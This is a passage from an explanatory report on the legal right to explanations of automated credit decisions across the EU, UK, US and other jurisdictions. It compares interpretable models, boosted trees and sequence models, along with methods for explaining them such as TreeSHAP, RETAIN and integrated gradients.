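The GDPR right depends on a solely automated decision, or on a score that nearly amounts to one. Lenders often put an employee somewhere in the process, so the applicant has to argue about how much that employee really did. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) avoids much of this argument because it applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision.

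The consumer can then ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as the processing's significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive treats these as parts of a right to human intervention, so the lender needs staff who can discuss the result. The lender must also tell consumers that the right exists.

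The directive takes effect through national laws, and lenders have to follow the version in their own country. It covers most consumer credit up to €100,000 but not mortgages or business loans. An ordinary phone subscription doesn't count as credit under the directive, because the customer pays for the service as it is provided. If CK applied for the same €10 contract today, she would still have to rely on the GDPR.

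This directive is probably the most important of the three laws for a lender that uses a transformer to produce a score and an analyst to approve loans. The duty still applies when an analyst is involved, and an analyst who sees only a score can't fulfil it.

### Is the system high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, managing workers, access to public benefits and assessing people's creditworthiness. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the creditworthiness entry has an exception for detecting financial fraud. A bank that freezes an account because its software flags possible fraud may therefore have to explain the decision under the GDPR but not under the AI Act.

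Three articles matter for explanations. Under Article 13, providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must include any information the system can supply that helps to explain the output. Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it does so. Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

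Article 86 applies to decisions based on the system's output, including those a person makes with the system's help. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure.

Article 86 is less clear about what the deployer has to say. In MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, Simona Demkova, a legal scholar at Leiden University, describes an immigration officer who refuses a travel permit after a search in ETIAS, the EU's system for screening visitors who don't need a visa. Demkova thinks the officer could probably comply by reporting that the search led to the refusal and that someone had checked the output by hand, though the traveller would learn almost nothing from this. The officer couldn't say much more, because only the provider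 knows how the system reached its result, and Article 86 doesn't mention the provider. Demkova suggests reading the Act as requiring deployers to consult providers. A lender that buys its model can secure the provider's help by contract, and should do so before any refused applicant asks for an explanation.

BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organizations, reads the article more broadly. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that "meaningful" should have the same sense here as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and that an explanation should let people recognize a breach of the AI Act and complain about it. The article shares both the word and a purpose with the provision interpreted in that case, which supports the first claim. The second claim goes further than the text, since a lender can describe the main elements of a refusal without revealing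 whether it validated its model properly.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | Decision based on the output of an Annex III system, with significant effects that the person considers harmful |
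| A human decides with the model's help | Usually outside the right, unless the decision draws strongly on a score | Covered | Covered |
| Who must explain | Organization in charge of the data, including some credit agencies | Lender | Deployer |
| Content | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, with the significance and expected consequences | Assessment, logic and risks of the processing, its effects on the decision | Role of the AI system, main elements of the decision |
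| Human review | Through Article 22(3), if the decision rests on a contract or consent | Part of the same right | None in Article 86 |
| Start date | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026 on paper |

### Does another explanation right come first?

Article 86(3) limits the AI Act's right to an explanation to cases where other EU law doesn't already provide one. BEUC concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply when the GDPR right to an explanation does. Article 86 therefore adds very little in consumer credit. An applicant already has a right to an explanation under the GDPR if software refuses the loan by itself, and under the Consumer Credit Directive if an employee refuses it with the software's help.

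The directive doesn't cover mortgages, or business loans to sole traders, who aren't acting as consumers when they apply for them. If a human makes the decision in either case, Article 86 may be the only one of the three rights available. It may also matter more outside credit, for instance when a recruiter rejects a job applicant after reading a ranking.

The limit applies only "to the extent" that another law provides the right, so one can argue that a lender must still explain whatever Article 86 adds, which in practice is mainly the AI system's role. A lender could avoid the argument by describing that role in one sentence in every refusal letter.

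### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

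Articles 13 and 26 are in the postponed sections, so providers don't yet have to supply the information for interpreting the output, and deployers don't yet have to announce that they use a high-risk system. The amending regulation doesn't change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since the general date of 2 August 2026.

Article 86 probably has little effect yet. Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in a postponed section, so a lender could argue that there are no "high-risk" systems for Article 86 to cover until December 2027. The amended Article 111(2) gives the lender a stronger argument. It exempts operators, including deployers, if their high-risk system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start, unless the system's design changes significantly from that date. Read literally, the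 exemption already covers every scoring model in use today, and it could last for years. But systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The wording of the exemption is against the opposite reading, though there are reasonable arguments for it based on the law's purpose. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by the lack of standards and national authorities, and a bank needs neither to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. They also explicitly moved the dates of several other provisions and could have done the same for Article 86. Given the wording, an applicant refused in December 2026 would do better to cite the GDPR or the consumer credit rules.

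The exemption also gives lenders a reason to keep records of how their models change. Replacing an LSTM with a transformer after December 2027 would presumably count as a significant change in design, but retraining the LSTM on last month's payments might not.

### Is the GDPR itself about to change?

The European Commission proposed a rewrite of Article 22 on 19 November 2025, in the same package as the AI Act changes. The new version would drop the right not to be subject to an automated decision and instead list the conditions under which an organization may make one. Those conditions would still be a contract, legal authorization or explicit consent. For contracts, the new version would add that automation can be necessary even if a human could have made the decision. Applicants could then no longer object, as they can today, that a bank didn't need to automate because it could have used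 a loan officer.

The rights to human intervention, to contest the decision, and to meaningful information under Article 15(1)(h) would remain. But the Commission also wants to let organizations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might try to refuse a request on this ground when an applicant wants the explanation for a dispute about a loan. That argument would be weak after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the Court held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let the person contest the decision.

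EU governments agreed a common position on the data protection changes on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which they will use to negotiate with the European Parliament. The current Article 22 stays in force until the Council and Parliament adopt the same text, so a lender designing its explanations now should follow the current rules.

### Does UK law apply instead?

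The UK has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. This should make it harder for a lender to claim that an employee who merely passes on a score is meaningfully involved.

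The general ban is gone, but Article 22B keeps a restriction for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, and for decisions that rely on one newly created legal ground for using data. Otherwise, a British lender may automate a significant decision on any lawful ground if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give the affected person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government add detail by regulation, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

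Article 22C requires "information" about the decision but doesn't say explicitly that this means reasons. The right of access in Article 15(1)(h) still helps, because the UK kept the phrase about meaningful information on the logic involved. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and the SCHUFA ruling into account when they interpret that phrase, but neither binds them, since both came after the UK left the EU's legal system. An applicant refused by a bank in Leeds might therefore first have to persuade a judge that the bank must explain the procedure it actually applied, which the bank would already have to do in Vienna.

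## Finding the duty that applies in the United States and elsewhere

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but credit applicants have had a narrower right since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons in an adverse action notice. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a transformer made the decision, so the applicant does not have to argue about how much a human was involved. From January 2027, rules in California and Colorado will also cover automated decisions in other fields, such as hiring and housing.

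### What an adverse action notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B, which it issues under the Act. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender must send the notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender can give its reasons in the notice or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. If they ask, it must answer within 30 days. Businesses also have a right to reasons, but those with revenue above $1 million have to ask in writing. The rule therefore protects sole traders, whom the EU's consumer credit directive leaves out.

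The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a lender can't simply cite "internal standards or policies" or say that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score. In the example account, a letter reporting a score of 0.072 against a required 0.5 would be accurate but would still break the rule. Congress wanted people to be able to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake, and an applicant who knows only the score can't do either. Congress also expected that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions.

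Lenders normally give up to four reasons. Regulation B sets no number, but the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A reason can be as short as "length of residence", because the lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if it looks odd.

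The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample forms, one of which lists 23 reasons for the lender to tick, such as "Bankruptcy" and "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", plus a space for others. The lender can't just tick the closest reason. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

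Many lenders combine a model with a human reviewer. The reasons they give for a refusal must then come from the stage the applicant failed. If the application fails at the model stage, the reasons must come from the model. If it passes that stage but an analyst refuses it, they must come from what the analyst reviewed. If the score is borderline and an analyst then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both.

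### Picking the principal reasons

The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit score. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Another method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

This is easy with a scorecard, which gives each factor its own points. With a sequence model, the lender must first decide what counts as a factor. Suppose the lender in the example account treats each month's payment as a factor. Its rule only multiplies and adds, so the final score of 0.072 splits exactly into four contributions. If nobody has a debt settlement on record, the lowest passing score is 0.648, the score of people who missed the first two payments and made the last two. Suppose also that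 90 percent of applicants pay on time in any given month.

| Month | This applicant | People who just passed | Difference | All applicants, average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | −0.512 | +1.024 | 0.410 | +0.102 |
| 2 | −0.64 | −0.64 | 0 | 0.512 | −1.152 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.64 | −1.44 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant did worse only in month 3. Compared with everyone, the applicant also did worse in month 2. The choice of comparison could determine whether the applicant spots a mistake. If the bank had wrongly recorded the missed payment in month 2, correcting it would lead to approval, but a notice based on the first comparison wouldn't mention month 2. Listing both months is safer.

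The lender could also treat the whole record as one factor and write "missed payments", which is true but less useful. "Number of missed payments" would be wrong because the order matters too.

### Key factors for a credit score

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender uses information from a credit bureau. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant of their right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. Since 21 July 2011, a lender that used a credit score has also had to disclose it (Federal Register, 2011). Along with the score, the lender must list up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit.

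The key factors explain the bureau's score, while the principal reasons explain the lender's decision. The CFPB's commentary states explicitly that the key factors can't replace the principal reasons, so a lender that feeds a bureau score into its own LSTM needs both. The bureau can supply the key factors but not the principal reasons, because it doesn't know how the LSTM weighed the bureau score against twelve months of payments.

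### The circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB has twice addressed models that people can't understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that the law doesn't permit lenders to use algorithms that prevent them from identifying accurate reasons for their decisions, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A footnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so the lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

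Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders that use AI may not rely on the checklist in the model forms when its reasons don't accurately and specifically describe the decision. According to the law firm BH Law PLLC's summary of one example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough if a model refused someone because of their profession. In another example, which is closer to the models that read transactions, a lender that cuts a credit limit because of where someone shops would probably have to give details, such as the type of shop, and not just "purchasing history".

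Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency didn't dispute any of the documents' conclusions. The agency's stated reason was a general policy against issuing guidance.

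The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns adverse action notices. The agency removed the provisions on disparate impact (when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others), narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programs run by for-profit lenders.

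So the duty to explain survives almost intact. The statute still requires specific reasons, Regulation B still requires the principal ones, and the commentary still requires them to match the factors actually scored. The withdrawn circular's warning against ticking the closest box also appears in Appendix C. None of these has an exception for complicated models. Lenders and applicants have lost the agency's statement that complexity is no excuse and its footnote on validating post-hoc explanations. A lender could now argue that it needn't validate these explanations, but it would struggle to show that its reasons were accurate without having checked them. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on using the withdrawn documents in court, where a judge may still find their reasoning persuasive.

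The end of the disparate-impact provisions may harm applicants more than the loss of the circulars does. An adverse action notice can't show one applicant that a model treats a whole group badly, just as one parent's file couldn't reveal such a pattern in the Dutch childcare scandal.

### California

Businesses must comply with California's new rules on automated decision-making technology by 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

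Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares California's rules with Colorado's. Before a California business uses automated decision-making technology, it must tell people which categories of their data affect the output, how it uses that output, and what happens to those who opt out. Someone who asks for access can learn the system's purpose, how it processed their data to produce the output, what the output was, and how the business used it. The business must generally offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. This requirement doesn't apply to tools that only assess whether a job applicant or student can do the work, provided that they function properly and don't unlawfully discriminate.

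This is much closer to the European model than to an adverse action notice. It will help rejected job applicants more than people refused a bank loan, most of whom will gain little from it. The rules were made under a privacy act that exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, and that includes most of what a bank holds in a loan file.

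### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, mostly requires disclosure. It drops the original law's impact assessments, risk programs and duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, so organizations can't avoid it by involving a human, as they can in California. Organizations must announce that they use the technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of a bad outcome for someone, they must send that person a plain description of the decision and the technology's part in it, and explain the person's rights.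 They must also provide a simple way to ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of data it used. The person can have wrong data corrected, but not a score or a prediction, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The Colorado act doesn't expressly entitle people to the reasons for a decision, as the 2024 law would have. But the human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output, so the organization still has to be able to produce them. Credit applicants get reasons under federal law, and the lender can use the same notice to comply with both laws if it adds what Colorado requires. A bank that freezes an account over suspected fraud will often owe no explanation under the act, because it excludes fraud prevention.

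The start date is still in some doubt. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January and held a hearing on a draft on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a grace period of at least twelve months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. xAI has also sued over the 2024 law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the new law, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended. A business would be unwise to rely on the suspension, since the date in the statute hasn't changed. Only the attorney general can enforce the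 act, so a person who gets no explanation can complain but can't sue under it.

### Brazil, China and India

Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions, including credit profiling. They can also request clear information about the criteria and procedures used. If a company withholds that information as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

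Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law applies when an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests. The person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, whose duties take effect in stages, gives people no right to an explanation of an automated decision. It requires organizations to keep data accurate and complete if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. It also lets people who consented to the processing ask for a summary of their data and of what the organization does with it.

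### What US and EU law demand of a sequence model

US credit law requires a few true principal reasons for a decision, while EU law requires an intelligible account of how the system used the person's data. To meet the US duty, a lender whose transformer reads a sequence of 2,048 symbols must group them into factors a person would recognize, such as late rent payments, and then rank those factors by how much they lowered the score. It can't give a hidden state or one number in an embedding as a reason, because nobody could act on it. It can leave out everything that helped the applicant, and it needn't explain how the model treats time.

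In Europe, the lender must explain how the model treats time if that affected the result. In the example account, it would tell the applicant that it used four months of payment history and checked for debt settlements, that recent payments count for more than old ones, and that the missed payments in months 2 and 3 offset most of the benefit of the two payments made. An American lender could send the same applicant a single line, "missed payments in months 2 and 3".

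## Choosing between an interpretable model, boosted trees and a sequence model

A lender's choice of model largely determines which explanations it can give later. With a scorecard, the lender can get the reasons for a refusal without extra work. A transformer needs a separate explanation method, tests of that method, and staff who understand both. It makes sense to find out what the more complicated model adds before committing to this extra work.

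### Five models of the same record

A lender might want to predict missed loan payments from its customers' payment histories. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. It needs a fixed list of inputs, so the lender must first summarize each history, for example as the number of missed payments. Boosted trees need summaries too. Each tree is a short flow chart of yes/no questions that ends in a number. The training algorithm adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the score is the sum of the numbers from perhaps hundreds of trees. A feed-forward network passes summaries through layers of learned weights. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors along the payment series itself, and recurrent networks and transformers also take the events directly as input.

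| Model | Hard to follow | Exact explanation | Approximate explanation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Very little, if the summaries are few and meaningful | Points for each summary | None needed | Order and timing, unless a summary records them |
| Boosted trees | The sum of hundreds of flow charts | Path through each tree; Shapley values under stated assumptions | Short description of the whole model | Order and timing, unless a summary records them |
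| Feed-forward or convolutional network | Layers of learned features without names | Effect of changing a given input | Division of the score among inputs | Feed-forward: order and timing, as above. Convolutional: patterns longer than its detectors span |
| Recurrent network | Hidden state and gates | Effect of changing a given event | Division of the score among events | Old events that have faded from the hidden state |
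| Transformer | Layers of attention that mix events | Effect of changing a given event | Division of the score among events | Events beyond its maximum length |

For all five models, changing an input and running the model again shows exactly how the output changes. A statement such as "You would have got the loan if you had paid in month 2" is therefore as reliable for a transformer as for a scorecard. Explanations become approximate when they divide a score among inputs that interact, or describe a whole network in a few sentences.

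The order of the payments matters in the example account, so a model that uses only the number of missed payments can't reproduce the lender's decisions. Adding the number of months since the last missed payment is enough to distinguish the refused applicant from someone who missed the first two payments instead. A scorecard with a column for each month and weights of 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 and 1 reproduces the lender's rule exactly, as long as no applicant has a debt settlement, which would change the weights of the earlier months.

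### Why trees allow exact Shapley values

A Shapley value is an input's average contribution to the model's output over all orders in which the inputs could be revealed. Calculating it requires knowing what the model would output with some inputs hidden, and 30 inputs allow over a billion combinations of hidden and revealed. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Scott Lundberg and co-authors, avoids checking them one by one because a tree can output only the numbers at the ends of its branches.

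For example, a tree might first check whether the customer has missed at least two payments. If not, it adds 1 to the score. If so, it checks whether the latest miss was recent, and adds −1 if it was or 0 if it wasn't. If 20 percent of past customers had missed at least two payments, and half of those had missed one recently, the average output is 0.7. An applicant who meets both conditions gets −1. When TreeSHAP treats a feature as unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of past customers in each. Revealing the number of missed payments lowers the expected output from 0.7 to −0.5 if the timing of the latest miss is still unknown, and from 0.6 to −1 if it is known. TreeSHAP attributes the average of these two drops, 1.4, to the number of missed payments, and the remaining 0.3 to the recent miss.

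TreeSHAP moves down the tree, tracking what share of all the combinations of features would reach each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth, which is manageable. The Shapley values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree, so hundreds of trees aren't a problem.

The values are exact only under the algorithm's assumption about hidden inputs, and that assumption can be unrealistic. For example, even when the customer is known to have missed a payment recently, the algorithm above still uses an 80 percent chance of fewer than two missed payments. Another version of TreeSHAP fills in hidden inputs from a set of comparison customers and can produce different values. A lender should therefore record which version it used and any comparison customers.

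A recurrent network has no short list of end points to work through, and hiding one month's inputs changes every later hidden state, so each combination of inputs needs its own run. An LSTM that reads ten numbers a month for a year has 120 inputs and about 10^36 combinations, so software has to sample some combinations and estimate the rest.

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing time for Shapley estimates at 300 hours for 137,778 hospital patients and calls this infeasible. It is infeasible for a whole population, but about eight seconds per patient is no obstacle to writing one refusal letter. A better reason to hesitate is that the Shapley estimates were less faithful in seven of nine comparisons than integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a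 path from a baseline. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) also prefers integrated gradients, because the number of steps doesn't grow with the length of a patient's history.

A lender can recover exact values by grouping the inputs into factors that a person would recognize, which US credit law already encourages. Ten factors give only 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible factors, so a computer can run the network on all of them. The values are then exact for those factors, but they depend on what the lender substitutes for a hidden factor.

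### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin thinks that organizations making high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model in the first place, rather than explain an opaque one afterwards. She argues that simple and complicated methods usually perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful inputs, despite a common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from understanding the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

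Rudin also argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten. This is a strong argument against fitting a simple model to an LSTM and presenting it as the LSTM's reasoning. It is a weaker argument against explaining a single decision, since a statement such as "a payment in month 2 would have changed the result" can be exactly true without describing the rest of the model.

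Typing errors are a more practical reason to prefer a model with few inputs. COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case, needs more than 130. If staff enter 1 percent of them wrongly, over half of all assessments contain a mistake. A defendant can check three inputs much more easily than 130.

Good interpretable models take more effort to build. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three-rule alternative to COMPAS, searches for the list of rules that minimizes the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point. The resulting model predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It treats young men differently from young women, which would be illegal in a US credit decision. This is easy to see in the rules,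 but the same pattern in an LSTM could go unnoticed for years.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would only require organizations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The credit laws described earlier contain neither rule.

### How much accuracy is at stake

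One objection to Rudin's argument is that it assumes meaningful inputs already exist, whereas a bank has to create them from thousands of transactions. *TRUST-SCF* (2026), which presents a transformer for supply chain finance, gives recent average delay, highest use of the credit line, number of transactions and unpaid amount as typical examples. Braithwaite and colleagues argue that such summaries discard useful information, and that banks often drop the text of transactions altogether because it fits so badly into a table.

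Their Nubank model offers the best recent measurement for credit. It improved on boosted trees by 1.25 percent in AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. If the trees had scored 0.80, the new model would score 0.81. Nubank thought this worth deploying. It is large enough that a small improvement affects many people, including some who would otherwise be refused loans they could repay. But the new model also uses conventional summaries, so the comparison doesn't test events alone against summaries. It also doesn't show how much less accurate a carefully built scorecard would be, because boosted trees are opaque too.

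When the data contain no sequence, the evidence favours Rudin's view. *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification* (2026) tests a rule that compares an applicant's credit score with a cut-off that depends on the size of the loan. The rule did about as well as a transformer, boosted trees and logistic regression. However, there were only two inputs, so the transformer had no history in which to find patterns.

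The gap is larger for health records. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) predicted heart failure from 18 months of visits. Logistic regression on counts of each diagnosis, drug and procedure reached an AUC of 0.790. A feed-forward network using the same counts reached 0.826, and a recurrent network that read the visits in order reached 0.871. So a little under half of the gap came from using a more flexible model, and the rest from reading the sequence. However, the counts didn't distinguish last week's diagnosis from one made a year earlier, so adding a few summaries of timing might have recovered part of the difference.

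More complicated sequence models don't always do better than simpler ones. When Fan and colleagues predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, a recurrent network was right 59 percent of the time and a transformer only 24 percent, probably because the transformer had trained badly.

Studies of new sequence models often leave out the comparison that Rudin wants. *TRUST-SCF* excludes boosted trees from its main test because they would need handmade summaries, and Fan and colleagues compare only neural networks. A lender therefore has to run the comparison itself, on its own recent applicants, with summaries that record timing as well as totals. Even if the lender never uses the sequence model to make decisions, it can learn from the result. If the sequence model predicts much better, the lender can look for the pattern it found and try adding that pattern to the scorecard. If the sequence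 model still predicts substantially better after a serious attempt, there is a good case for using it, because wrong refusals also harm applicants.

### Models with a built-in explanation

Some models are designed to keep the accuracy of a sequence model while making its score easy to break down. Choi and colleagues built one such model, RETAIN, which matched the ordinary recurrent network's AUC of 0.871. RETAIN works in five steps.

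1. RETAIN turns the codes recorded at visit j into a list of numbers, v_j = W_emb x_j. Each code adds its own fixed column of the table W_emb.
2. A recurrent network reads the visits backwards from the latest and gives each one a weight, α_j. The weights add up to 1.
3. Another recurrent network, also reading backwards, produces a list of multipliers between −1 and 1 for each visit, β_j.
4. RETAIN combines the visits into c = Σ_j α_j β_j ⊙ v_j.
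5. A final table of weights W and a constant b turn c into a probability.

Because steps 1 and 4 only multiply and add, code k at visit j contributes α_j W(β_j ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) x_(j,k), where W_emb[:,k] is the code's column of W_emb. These contributions and b add up exactly to the score before it is converted into a probability. The order of visits still affects the score, because it changes the weights. Reversing one patient's visits lowered the predicted risk from 24.7 to 9.0 percent. Logistic regression on counts would have given the same risk both times.

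The split is exact, but it can give no credit to an event that changed the score. If the applicant in the example account had a debt settlement in month 3, the final score would rise from 0.072 to 0.168, because the settlement shrinks the effect of the first two months. Splitting the new score in RETAIN's way gives the four payments 0.128, −0.16, −0.8 and 1, and gives the settlement 0, although the settlement caused the whole change. RETAIN's formula likewise holds α and β fixed and ignores how a code affected them. The two recurrent networks that produce those weights are as opaque as any other. A lender that took its principal reasons directly from these contributions could miss one.

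In *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) tried combining an LSTM with a simpler model, the hidden Markov model. This model assumes that a sequence moves among a few unobserved states, with a fixed probability for each move and for what each state produces. A person can read those probabilities from a table. For payment records, one state might correspond to steady payment and another to falling behind, though the learned states may not be this easy to interpret.

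Krakovna and Doshi-Velez built a hybrid model by training a Markov model, feeding its state probabilities into the output layer, and training a small LSTM to fill in what the Markov model missed. They also tried training both parts together, which took about ten times as long. On computer code, adding ten Markov states to an LSTM with five memory cells improved the average log-probability of the next character from −2.54 to −2.33. With 20 cells, it improved only from −1.88 to −1.87. On heartbeat data from several patients, the hybrid did no better than the LSTM alone. They also fitted a Markov model to the hidden states of a trained LSTM, but it predicted text much worse than the hybrids did. Because the LSTM part of the hybrid remains opaque, the hybrid makes most sense when the LSTM can stay very small.

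*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) is a newer design for series of measurements. A convolutional network turns each short, overlapping segment of the series into learned numbers, Q. The model also sorts the raw values into ranges and records how often each range occurs in each segment, Z. It then sums the products of Z and Q over the segments, P_ij = Σ_k Z_ki Q_kj, and a linear layer turns P into the scores. In principle, each segment's share of a score can therefore be calculated exactly. The published importance values, however, separate positive from negative contributions and rescale each by the largest, so they no longer add up to the score.

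On four artificial datasets where the researchers knew which moments mattered, TimeSliver found them with an average precision of 0.94 to 0.99. The best competing method on each scored between 0.67 and 0.96. On real recordings of animal sounds, brain activity and engines, TimeSliver's lead in identifying the most important moments fell to about 2 percent. Across 26 standard classification tasks, it averaged 75.6 percent accuracy, against 74.3 percent for the best alternatives, but trailed by eight points on audio.

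*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) tested TimeSliver on viewing histories. Its explanations were consistently faithful, though integrated gradients on a transformer did slightly better. This evidence doesn't cover loan applications. Transactions arrive at irregular intervals and include text, so a lender would have to adapt TimeSliver's design and test it again.

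*EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the input. It replaces every 25 readings with one code from a learned list and applies ordinary explanation methods to the codes. This made the explanations shorter without any loss of accuracy. A lender could use the codes in a refusal letter only if it could give each one a meaning that applicants recognize.

### The dispute over attention weights

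An attention layer gives every event a weight, and many developers hoped that the largest weights would show the reasons for a decision without a separate explanation method. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this idea on LSTMs that read text in both directions and had an attention layer on top.

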